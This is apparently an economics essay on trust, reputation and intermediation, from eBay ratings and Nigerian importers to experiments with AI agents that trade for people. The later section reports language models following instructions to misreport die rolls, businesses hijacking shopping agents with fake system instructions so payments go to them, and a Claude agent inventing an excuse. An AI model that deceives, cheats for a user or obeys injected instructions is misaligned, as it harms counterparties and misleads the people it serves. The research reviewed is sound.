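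Lots sold 63 percent of the time under the established name and 56 percent of the time under the new ones. Taking both sales and prices into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1 percent more under the established name (a difference of 0.078 in log price), or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The 95 percent range runs from about −1 to 19 percent. Some of the premium may have come from old customers who trusted their own experience of Swanson more than the score. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had rated Swanson before made up 24 percent of bidders under the established name and 11 percent under the new ones.

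Since the goods and service were equally good, the premium just moved money from buyers to the established seller. Such a premium can still be useful, because a seller who would lose it by cheating has a reason to stay honest. It also doesn't measure how much trade the ratings make possible, since some buyers might have left eBay without them. *Reputation and adverse selection*, an economic study of eBay, estimates that the effect of removing the reputation system on the whole market would be far larger than the premium that reputable sellers earn.

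Negative ratings mattered less than Resnick and colleagues expected. They bought lots from three of the new sellers so they could give each seller one or two bad ratings, then listed 35 more matched pairs. The sellers with clean records sold 16 lots and those with bad ratings sold 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and didn't click through to the details.

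Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) found a much stronger reaction when they followed eBay sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales grew by 7 percent on average before the first negative rating but shrank by 7 percent afterward. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to quit, and in their last weeks they received more negative ratings than usual. Perhaps they had stopped caring about a record they would soon abandon, like the Zurich workers whose effort dropped sharply in the final rounds.

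### Ratings that lose information

Buyers can learn from ratings only if bad sellers get bad ratings, which seldom happened on eBay. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), buyers on the American site left negative feedback on 0.39 percent of the 44 million transactions in October 2011 and opened a formal dispute over 1 percent. So at least six in ten disputed purchases received no negative feedback.

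This is rating inflation, in which almost every seller has a nearly perfect score and the scores no longer separate good sellers from bad. One cause is that unhappy buyers often leave the site without rating anyone. Let *q* be the share of a seller's deals that go wrong, *u* the share of unhappy buyers who leave a rating, and *h* the share of happy buyers who do. If everyone who leaves a rating is honest, the share of negative ratings is

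*qu* / (*qu* + (1 − *q*)*h*).

Suppose that half of happy buyers leave a rating but only a tenth of unhappy ones do. A careful seller who disappoints 2 percent of buyers will have 99.6 percent positive ratings, and a careless one who disappoints 10 percent will have 97.8 percent. The share of buyers they disappoint differs by eight percentage points, but their ratings differ by less than two. The careless seller also has a one-in-three chance that the first 50 ratings are all positive. If all buyers left ratings, that chance would be about one in 200.

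Fear of retaliation also discouraged buyers from leaving bad ratings. Until May 2008, an eBay seller could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the marketplace's overall quality improved after eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively.

Inflated ratings hurt honest sellers as well as buyers. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, point out that a buyer may judge the whole platform by one bad purchase, so a careless seller can drive customers away from everyone else. Individual sellers can do little about this, but the platform can steer buyers toward better sellers. Nosko and Tadelis constructed a measure of seller quality that buyers could not see and used it in an experiment on eBay to show the benefits of doing so. An AI intermediary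 that inspected every delivery would also be able to judge sellers without relying on buyers to complain.

### Badges and refunds

eBay also began to vouch for sellers itself, by giving a badge to those who met its standards, and it promised refunds to buyers when a purchase went wrong. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui and colleagues, 2016) examines how the two worked together. The refund promise reduced the extra amount that buyers would pay for a badge, presumably because they now had less to fear from sellers without one. Sellers' quality improved, and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. Hui and colleagues estimate that buyer protection raised total welfare in the marketplace by 2.9 percent. Unlike the postcard premium, this estimate is for the marketplace as a whole, so it is not just a transfer from one side to the other.

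Algan and Cahuc's joint-venture example shows how a guarantee can make people more willing to invest. If the guarantee refunds 80 percent of any loss, an honest person who stands to gain 50 risks losing 20 instead of 100. The share of potential partners who must be honest for investing to be worthwhile then falls from two-thirds to about 29 percent. Many more deals become worthwhile, but cheats also find people willing to invest with them.

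Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) argue that buyer protection can backfire. In their model, it attracts honest and opportunistic sellers at different rates and may lead the opportunists to cheat more. In early data from Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay, buyers rated sellers less favorably when protection was stronger, which fits the model. The results may differ because of who paid for the refunds. Cheating stops being profitable if the platform recovers the money from the seller, but not if the platform or the buyer bears the loss.

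Badges also affect which sellers get customers. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026), eBay's badge was once the only sign of reputation on its search results page. eBay later changed the badge's criteria because it thought they were unfair to sellers, whose reviews could suffer from things outside their control. When eBay made the badge harder to earn, more new sellers entered the markets where more existing sellers had lost it (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019). This suggests that the badge had been helping established sellers keep newcomers out.

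### What distrust costs Nigerian importers

Small traders in Lagos import clothes, phones and cosmetics from countries such as China and Turkey, often from suppliers they cannot easily check. In *The value of face-to-face*, Startz (2021) surveyed 620 of these traders about their purchases in 2013 and 2014. The traders paid more than 97 percent of the money before the goods arrived.

These traders have to find out what suppliers currently sell (the search problem) and make sure that a supplier sends the goods after being paid (the contracting problem). Flying out to buy in person largely solves both, and 61 percent of the traders had done so at least once. But a buying trip to China cost $2,238 on average, more than the transport and port costs of the goods bought.

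Traders who order from home must give suppliers a reason not to keep the money and disappear. Suppose an order costs the supplier *c* and the trader pays *p* in advance. Let *δ* be the value today of one dollar of profit on the next order, allowing for the wait and for the chance that the trader never returns. An honest supplier earns *p* − *c* on each order, worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. A cheat keeps *p* once and loses the customer. Honesty pays if

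(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *p*,

which simplifies to *p* ≥ *c*/*δ*. If *δ* is 0.87, the trader must pay about 15 percent more than the goods cost to produce. Startz's average estimate of this premium is 15.5 percent. As a check, when traders both visited a country and ordered from it, they paid about 14 percent less per unit on their visits, and Startz had not used that figure to make the estimate.

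Startz separated the search problem from the contracting problem by using the fact that they affect different traders. Traders who often change suppliers can't promise much future business, so the contracting problem is worse for them. Search matters more for traders whose products change often, such as sellers of fashionable shoes. Startz estimates that traders who order from home get styles that are 1.7 months out of date on average.

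In Startz's model, solving the search problem alone would raise the welfare that Nigerians get from these imported goods by 4.5 percent, solving the contracting problem alone would raise it by 7 percent, and solving both would raise it by 14 percent. Consumer goods of this kind make up about 17 percent of Nigerian spending, so a 7 percent gain on them is worth at most about 1.2 percent of total spending. The benefit would shrink as the country got richer. With American levels of spending, traders would be large enough to afford frequent trips, and solving both problems would add only 6 percent.

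These results come from a model, and nobody has run an experiment that removes the problems completely. But the model helps explain why Nigerian traders made little use of an existing intermediary. The Chinese trading platform Alibaba offered an escrow service, which held the buyer's payment until the goods arrived, for 5 percent of the price. According to the model, 88 percent of traders buying from China would use the service if it caught every cheat. Only 31 percent had ever used Alibaba for anything. Startz infers that traders expected disputes to be decided correctly less than half the time.

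The supplier's sums show why accuracy matters so much. If escrow stops a cheat from keeping the money with probability *a*, cheating brings in only (1 − *a*)*p* on average, and the lowest price that keeps the supplier honest falls to

*c* / (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *δ*)).

With *δ* still at 0.87, an escrow service that catches half of all cheats cuts the premium from 15 to about 7 percent, which justifies its 5 percent fee. A service that catches only a fifth of cheats cuts the premium to about 12 percent, so the trader is better off without it. Startz writes that agents and financial services "simply transfer the contracting problem onto another party". An AI intermediary would likewise be worth paying for only if both sides expected it to settle disputes correctly.

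### A test of search and trust in Senegal

Wiles and Houeix (2024), in *Relational Frictions Along the Supply Chain*, used an experiment to separate the problem of finding a supplier from the problem of trusting one. They connected a randomly chosen 80 percent of 1,862 small clothing businesses in Dakar to three suppliers in Turkey through WhatsApp. Some of the connected businesses received only the introduction.

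Others also got help judging the suppliers. Wiles and Houeix added some businesses to a group chat where buyers could exchange information, and recommended one supplier based on test orders. They told other businesses that any supplier with consistently bad ratings would lose access to 150 to 200 potential customers, and that the suppliers knew this. Another group got both kinds of help.

The introductions alone improved what the shops sold. Mystery shoppers were 25 percent more likely to find what they asked for at shops that had received an introduction, and the goods they bought were 32 percent more likely to be high quality. But without help in judging suppliers, the relationships tended not to last. In the six months after the study ended, businesses that had received this help ordered almost four times as much from the Turkish suppliers as businesses that had received only an introduction.

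Monthly profits rose by an average of $82, or 44 percent, among all the businesses with an introduction. The estimate falls by about half when Wiles and Houeix limit the influence of extreme values, and most of the gain went to businesses that were already among the most profitable. Local wholesalers probably lost sales. The businesses did not end up with more suppliers overall, which suggests that they replaced a local wholesaler with a Turkish one.

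### E-commerce reaches Chinese villages

By 2018, the Chinese shopping platform Taobao had named more than 3,000 "Taobao villages" for their large online sales. Their success encouraged governments to bring e-commerce to other villages. Couture, Faber and colleagues tested this approach in *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2021), with a large e-commerce company that was expanding into the Chinese countryside under a government program. In each village, the company subsidized deliveries and set up a terminal with a manager who helped people buy and sell. Villagers could pay in cash when a parcel arrived, so they didn't need to trust a distant seller with their money.

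Couture and colleagues randomly assigned 60 villages to the program and 40 to a control group. The company reached 38 of the program villages and 5 of the control villages, so the researchers used the random assignment as an instrument for whether the program reached a village.

After a year, the researchers found no significant effect on incomes. The company's records from about 12,000 villages, some in the program for more than two years, suggest that the researchers had not simply measured too early. Villagers in those records made almost 50 purchases for every parcel they sent out to sell. Taobao villages were therefore a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

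The program helped some people as consumers. About 15 percent of households used it, and their cost of living fell by 5 percent, which averages to about 0.75 percent across all households. Users tended to be younger and richer and to live in more remote places. Couture and colleagues lacked the data to compare these gains with the program's cost.

The gains were concentrated in villages that previously had no commercial parcel delivery. Villages that already had it also got a terminal, a manager and the option to pay on arrival, but gained little. For most villagers, the lack of delivery had been a bigger obstacle than a lack of trust.

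### Management and male relatives in Indian textile plants

Bhave's case for an AI supervisor relies partly on a trial in Indian weaving firms. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with a control group. The trial covered 28 plants in 17 firms, and the consultants introduced basic routines such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Within three years, the firms that received the consulting had also opened more plants.

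According to Bloom and colleagues, the owners had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information about them. Competition had not driven out badly managed firms, partly because better firms could not expand to replace them. Like the owners Bhave interviewed, these owners trusted only relatives with decisions. The number of male relatives explained more than three times as much of the variation in firm size as management quality did.

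Bhave infers that a loyal AI supervisor could do the work of those relatives. But the trial changed how the plants operated without changing whom the owners trusted, and the same families stayed in charge. The 17 percent gain is therefore evidence that plants can benefit from better routines under their existing owners. An AI system that recorded defects and stock might produce a similar gain if managers acted on its reports, but the gain would come from better management rather than trust.

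The trial offers some indirect support for Bhave. An early version of the study reported that owners delegated more decisions once they had better information, and opened new plants without waiting for more sons to grow up. Better information may have partly made up for a lack of trust, as it did in the Zurich markets with shared records.

The link between relatives and firm size is much weaker evidence, because it is only a correlation. Families with several sons may open more plants so that each son has one to run. In that case, an AI supervisor would not lead a family with one son to expand. Even if distrust limits the firm, the owner might worry about a stranger stealing customers or making secret deals with suppliers, which cameras on the production line would not reveal.

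Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the trial for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still clearly better managed than the control group. The most common explanations were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. Software would remain in place when managers left, but a busy director could ignore its reports as easily as a consultant's advice. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms in the study.

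A direct test would be to install AI monitoring in randomly chosen firms and record whether their owners began to hire managers from outside the family. If output rose but the owners still hired only relatives, the system would have improved management without replacing trust.

### New trade and diverted trade

Even when an intermediary clearly increases sales between strangers, those sales may replace others. Suppose a shop in Dakar buys jeans for $45 a pair from a local wholesaler, whose cost is $40. An intermediary then introduces a Turkish supplier who can deliver the same jeans at a cost of $33 and charges $38. If the shop switches, it gains $7 a pair, the Turkish supplier gains $5, and the wholesaler loses $5. Together they gain $7, the difference between the two sellers' costs.

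If no wholesaler had stocked the jeans, the same $38 sale would have added $17, the full difference between what the jeans are worth to the shop and what they cost to supply. If the Turkish supplier's cost had been $40, the same as the wholesaler's, the sale would have added nothing. Yet in all three cases the intermediary could report one sale to a satisfied customer.

Diverted trade can therefore be valuable, but only if the new seller is better or cheaper than the old one. Gupta, Samaniego de la Parra and Shenoy (2026), in *Do search frictions in retail cause upstream misallocation?*, gave price information to randomly chosen shops in Lusaka, Zambia, which made them up to 8.7 percentage points more likely to buy from a new supplier. The researchers suggest such changes can direct demand toward more productive suppliers and lower prices for consumers. In the postcard experiment, by contrast,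 buyers who chose the established name got nothing better, because the same dealer filled every order.

To find out how much trade is new, researchers have to include people who did not use the intermediary. In *Search Costs, Intermediation, and Trade*, Bergquist, McIntosh and Startz (2024) did this with an experiment on a trading platform in Uganda. They estimate that trade rose by 6 percent between markets with access to the platform, but by only 1 percent across all markets. Part of that gap arises because routes between markets with access carry only some of the total trade. If they carried a quarter of it, for example, a 6 percent rise on them would add 1.5 percent to the total. A final rise of 1 percent would then mean that about a third of the extra trade had moved from other routes.

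Few Ugandan farmers used the platform themselves. Larger traders used it to buy crops where they were cheap and sell them where they were expensive, which narrowed the price gaps between markets and raised farmers' revenue. Measuring the platform's full effect therefore means including farmers who didn't use it and subtracting the trade that other routes lost from the platform's sales.

An intermediary is most likely to create new trade when fear of being cheated keeps people from trading at all and the goods can reach them. eBay's refund promise probably created some new trade this way. When people would have bought from someone anyway, as most shops in Dakar would, an intermediary mainly changes whom they buy from, and society gains only to the extent that the new seller is better than the old one.

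## What have experiments with AI intermediaries found?

eBay's refunds and Alibaba's escrow service followed fixed rules. An AI intermediary could also read a contract, inspect a delivery or haggle over a price, which used to take a person. Researchers have now tested AI systems in some of these roles, both in simulations and with people who had money or belongings at stake.

### How AI could make dealings safer

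The economic case for AI intermediaries is that they could lower transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that these are often costs of human labor, and that AI agents could do the same work very cheaply.

AI agents could save people time checking facts. Someone buying a used car, for example, usually knows less about it than the seller does. An agent could compare the seller's statements with other records and find discrepancies that would take a person hours to uncover. Evans and colleagues expect a similar saving from truthful AI.

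After the deal, an agent could track the order for weeks at almost no cost and report problems that eBay's ratings often missed.

An agent can also limit what each side learns. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applicants who want to know about maternity leave but fear that asking will count against them. If every applicant's agent asks every question the law allows, asking about leave reveals nothing about any one applicant.

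Cheaper contracts would make smaller deals worthwhile. Suppose a deal would leave two firms $300 better off in total, but a proper contract costs $500 in legal fees. The firms must either trust each other or give up the deal. If an AI agent can write and enforce the contract for $5, they gain $295 without trusting each other any more than before.

Making applications easier to write can also do harm. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that AI help with application essays makes job seekers more likely to be hired. But if everyone uses it, employers receive far more applications. An employer who spends five minutes on each needs about four hours to read 50 applications and about 42 hours to read 500, even though there is still only one job to fill. This is congestion, in which each person's use of a tool that saves them effort creates more work for others.

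When AI agents compare prices, sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare, which economists call price obfuscation. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Fake identities may also become harder to detect, which would weaken reputation systems. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave the net effect on welfare to be settled by future evidence.

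### Selling a secret without giving it away

An inventor who wants funding has to show investors the idea, but investors who have seen it no longer need to pay for it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this old problem. The title combines "AI" with "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement).

The inventor and the investor each have an AI agent. Both agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents secret from everyone outside. The deal then goes as follows:

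1. The investor gives one agent a budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the secret.
2. The inventor's agent shows the secret to the investor's agent, which judges what it is worth.
3. The agents bargain over a price within the budget.
4. If both accept, the system releases the secret to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, it deletes the whole session.

Suppose the invention would be worth $1 million with the investor's help but only $400,000 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the $400,000, and the investor gets nothing. With the sealed agents, the two can share a gain of $600,000. In the model they split it equally, so the inventor ends up with $700,000 and the investor with $300,000.

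The inventor and the investor need not trust each other, but they do have to trust the hardware, which hackers sometimes break into. Stephenson and colleagues would therefore divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each colluder's breach has a probability *p* of coming to light, and every colluder pays a penalty *C* when any breach does, collusion does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

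*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a penalty of $1 million and a one-in-five chance of detection, a single provider could be trusted with a secret worth up to $250,000. If three providers had to collude, the limit would rise to about $2.9 million.

This is a model, and its results depend on how well the investor's agent can judge an invention from inside the sealed system. Stephenson and colleagues allow for random errors and conclude that a budget cap and a minimum acceptable price preserve most of the gains. But the errors might not be random, because an inventor has an incentive to describe a worthless idea in a way that misleads the agent.

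### When a partner's AI decides

People may also be reluctant to deal with an AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games online for money. One player in each pair had support from ChatGPT, which sometimes made the decision in that player's place. The player still received the winnings, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was hurting that player.

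The table shows how people behaved in four of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, players win by making the same choice.

| Behavior | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
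|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Makes the most common choice in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |

Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of their effect on the players' payoffs. The index was 0.69 for decisions toward a human and 0.65 for decisions toward ChatGPT. When players didn't know which of the two was deciding, it was 0.71, so the loss disappeared even though they expected partners to use ChatGPT. Letting people personalize ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves did not help.

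The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. When AI was used openly, each player made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. ChatGPT also gave players no reason to be more trusting, because it only replaced a player and didn't check or guarantee anything. The experiment therefore measures a reluctance that an AI intermediary would have to overcome, but not what a useful one could achieve.

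*Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025) found that working with a chatbot can make people less helpful or generous toward others. The analysis suggests this happened because women in the study came to trust the chatbot's goodwill less. If the effect is general, AI intermediaries could lead to more deals but make people less kind to strangers.

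### Cheating through a machine

An agent that acts for one side may also make that side less honest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 597 people privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

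| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people profit from lies without telling the machine to lie. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, gave almost the same results.

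Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between instructions for humans and for AI. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of such instructions in this experiment and a similar one on tax evasion, even though refusing cost them money.

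About 15 in every 100 instructions asked for complete cheating. Human agents would carry out four to six of these and AI agents about 14, so replacing human agents with AI agents would more than double complete cheating even if the number of requests for it stayed the same.

Warnings reduced the cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. The operator of an AI intermediary could add a similar ban for each type of deal, but would have to foresee each type of cheating.

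The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings, so newer models were not always better. The results from the dial don't depend on how a language model responds to unethical requests, because they show what people ask for when they don't have to say it outright. An owner who told Bhave's AI supervisor only to keep customers satisfied might get false quality reports without requesting them.

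### A simulated market of agents

If both buyers and sellers use agents, the agents have to find each other and compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a market built at Microsoft. The larger version had 100 imaginary customers and 300 imaginary businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, with an AI agent for each.

They measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

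*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer and *P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average, a customer who gets the right one for $13 gains $17. A customer who pays $13 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $13.

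In one test, where a perfect search tool showed each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible for customers. Results were worse with a more realistic search tool, but the leading models still did better than a shopper who always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. The agents had to ask businesses about prices and amenities, so this is some evidence that agents can reduce the effort of gathering information.

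Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted their first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food.

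Bansal and colleagues also let businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews and text that imitated system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* describes a similar weakness in groups of agents, which often accept whatever other agents tell them unless they are instructed to be skeptical.

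Newer models have replaced these, so the exact rates are out of date. The simulated market also lacked ratings and refunds, and agents could not learn from earlier purchases, so manipulators never lost business because of a bad reputation. The welfare measure counts only customers. If a restaurant cuts its price by $2, the customers' total rises by $2, even though the restaurant loses $2.

### Trials with real belongings and real money

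*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests AI agents in bargaining between firms and suppliers. An agent can get its user a better deal without making the two sides better off overall, so the paper distinguishes between creating value, transferring it to the other side and destroying it, for example by delaying a good deal.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let 69 of its employees trade belongings through agents based on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. When asked, 46 percent said they would pay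 for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. In one case, the same buyer got a broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did.

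Suppose the bike was worth $20 to the seller and $80 to the buyer. The sale adds $60 in value whether the price is $38 or $65. At $38 the seller gains $18 and the buyer $42, while at $65 the seller gains $45 and the buyer $15. The higher price obtained by the stronger model therefore shifts $27 from the buyer to the seller without adding any value.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The extra deals may have created value, but some may have replaced deals that Haiku users would have made.

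People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as Opus users did, with averages of 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Users' ratings might therefore be a poor way to tell which agents are good. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites other early evidence that weaker agents lose to stronger ones. It also mentions possible remedies, such as a basic agent for everyone or credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability.

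The user's skill may matter too. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. The researchers, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" (abstract excerpted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025). In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

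Project Deal shows that agents can find and close real deals, but it provides little evidence about trust between strangers. The traders were colleagues who would see each other at work, so they had little reason to fear being cheated. Anthropic also did not report how much people gained from the trades in total.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured the total gains of groups whose members traded with each other. In the experiment, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, with bonuses that depended on their gains. Each color was worth a different amount to each player, so a good trade could benefit both sides. The researchers divided each group's total gains by the most the group could have gained. In an earlier study, groups without AI had reached 54 percent of the maximum.

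Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on moves that players had planned, and a "delegate" made moves that players could not veto. Players could ignore the AI in every game. Access to the delegate raised the groups' gains, measured as a share of the maximum, by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the advisor and about 3 for the coach.

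The result for the delegate is promising but uncertain. If the delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The abstract nevertheless calls the increase significant. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so access to AI was not randomly assigned. When the AI played all three seats in a simulation, it reached only 60 percent, slightly less than the 62 percent implied for people who used it part of the time. This could mean the 8-point increase is partly luck.

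Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the kinds of help to people rejecting or weakening the AI's proposals, often in favor of more cautious trades. Time pressure may also have contributed, because players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI used more than ten of those seconds, leaving less time to consider its advice.

The delegate may also have helped people who did not use it. Trades that players proposed without AI created 13 to 16 percent more value in the delegate games than in the other two kinds of game. But only 19 percent of players wanted the delegate in future games, while 44 percent wanted the advisor. An intermediary that creates more value might attract fewer users because it gives them less control.

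### Whom the intermediary serves

The other side of a deal may have little reason to believe an agent that bargains well for its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring to a market and "bowling-shoe" agents that the market lends them, as a bowling alley lends shoes. The market's agent can use the market's data, but it may steer users toward whatever earns the market more. An agent that users bring is more likely to follow their wishes, so a seller has little reason to believe a buyer's agent when it claims that the goods arrived broken.

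*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) argues that even agents that serve their own users well can leave everyone worse off, and proposes mediation to prevent this. A mediator would need to gain nothing from favoring either side. The sealed system for selling secrets comes closest to this, because each side has its own agent and neither can take anything until both agree.

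Even a neutral intermediary can be wrong because it guesses. In Project Deal, an agent arranging an outing with a colleague's dog apologized for a slow reply and claimed it had been busy moving into a new home. The made-up excuse was harmless, but a made-up delivery date or safety certificate would not be.

Suppose an intermediary receives 100 disputes, and the evidence is clear in 80 of them. If it refers the other 20 to a person, it makes 80 correct rulings and no wrong ones. If it guesses on those 20 and is right half the time, it makes 90 correct rulings and 10 wrong ones, and nobody knows which are wrong. Guessing would score higher on a test that counted only correct answers, but a trader might prefer an intermediary that indicates when it cannot tell.

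*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) warns against trying to maximize people's trust in language models, because this could make people rely on them too much.

An intermediary that rates people's conduct also needs a standard of good conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI models judge more than 40,000 invented decisions in which self-interest conflicted with the common good. They then used a theoretical model to study how cooperation would develop among people who adopted the AI models' standards.

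### Growth and other missing outcomes

These experiments measured cooperation, honesty, prices and, in the chip game, the total gain from trade, but none measured economic growth. The chip experiment took each participant about an hour and Project Deal's market lasted a week, while growth depends on what whole economies produce over years.

Growth figures could also leave out much of the benefit. Gross domestic product measures new production, so it doesn't rise when a used snowboard passes from one employee to another, even if both employees are better off.

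The experiments also do not show whether people who deal through AI come to trust strangers more, or how often an AI intermediary prevents fraud between strangers who have a real chance to cheat. To find out, researchers could introduce an AI intermediary in randomly chosen markets, as Bergquist and colleagues did with a trading platform in Uganda, and count frauds and lost sales as well as completed deals.

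AI already acts as an intermediary between strangers in hiring. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which job seekers had better outcomes when an AI interviewed them than when a person did. Output may have risen if the AI matched people to jobs they would do well, but some of these job seekers' gains may have come at other applicants' expense, as with the Montreal training program.

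## Can estimates of trust and growth be applied to AI intermediaries?

Since nobody has measured how AI intermediaries affect economic growth, their advocates use a figure from research on countries. The World Economic Forum article, for example, uses Deloitte's estimate of half a point of growth for every ten points of trust. Whether that figure applies to AI intermediaries depends partly on what they change in a single deal.

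### When a deal is worth the risk

Trusting someone resembles placing a bet, as Coleman argued in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. Let *P* be the chance that the other party deals honestly, *G* the gain if they do, and *L* the loss if they don't. On average the truster ends up with

*PG* − (1 − *P*)*L*,

which is above zero only if *P* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Algan and Cahuc's threshold for a joint venture is one case of this rule.

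With a gain of 20 and a loss of 80, a deal is worth making only if the chance that the partner is honest exceeds 80/100, or 0.8. If only 70 percent of potential partners are honest, cautious people rightly stay out of such deals. A chatbot that convinced them that 90 percent were honest would cost them an average of 10 on each deal they added (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 80 = −10). An intermediary that raised the real share to 90 percent would earn them an average of 10 a deal before its fee (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10). Counting only new deals would not distinguish the chatbot from the intermediary.

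Society loses less than the victim does when a deal goes wrong, because part of the victim's loss goes to the cheat. If the cheat gets 60 of the 80, only 20 disappears. At 70 percent honesty, each added deal then creates 8 in total on average (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20), not counting what the honest partner earns, even though the truster loses 10 on average. If the profit of 60 tempted more people to cheat, the total would turn negative once fewer than half of partners were honest.

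An intermediary can improve the odds in more than one way. Coleman tells of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros one Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release a repaired ship without £200,000. Hambros asked a bank in Amsterdam to pay, and the money was available within minutes, though the shipowner had signed nothing. As a guarantor, Hambros would have lost the money if the shipowner had defaulted. An adviser only vouches for someone, and so risks only a reputation for good judgment.

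Most proposed AI intermediaries are closer to advisers, and an adviser can help without making anyone more honest. Suppose an AI system checks 100 potential partners, 70 of them honest, and approves 63 of the honest ones and 6 of the other 30. About 91 percent of the approved partners are honest, so the truster gains about 11 per deal. But the seven honest people the system rejects lose business and may never learn why.

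### Why the growth figure may not transfer

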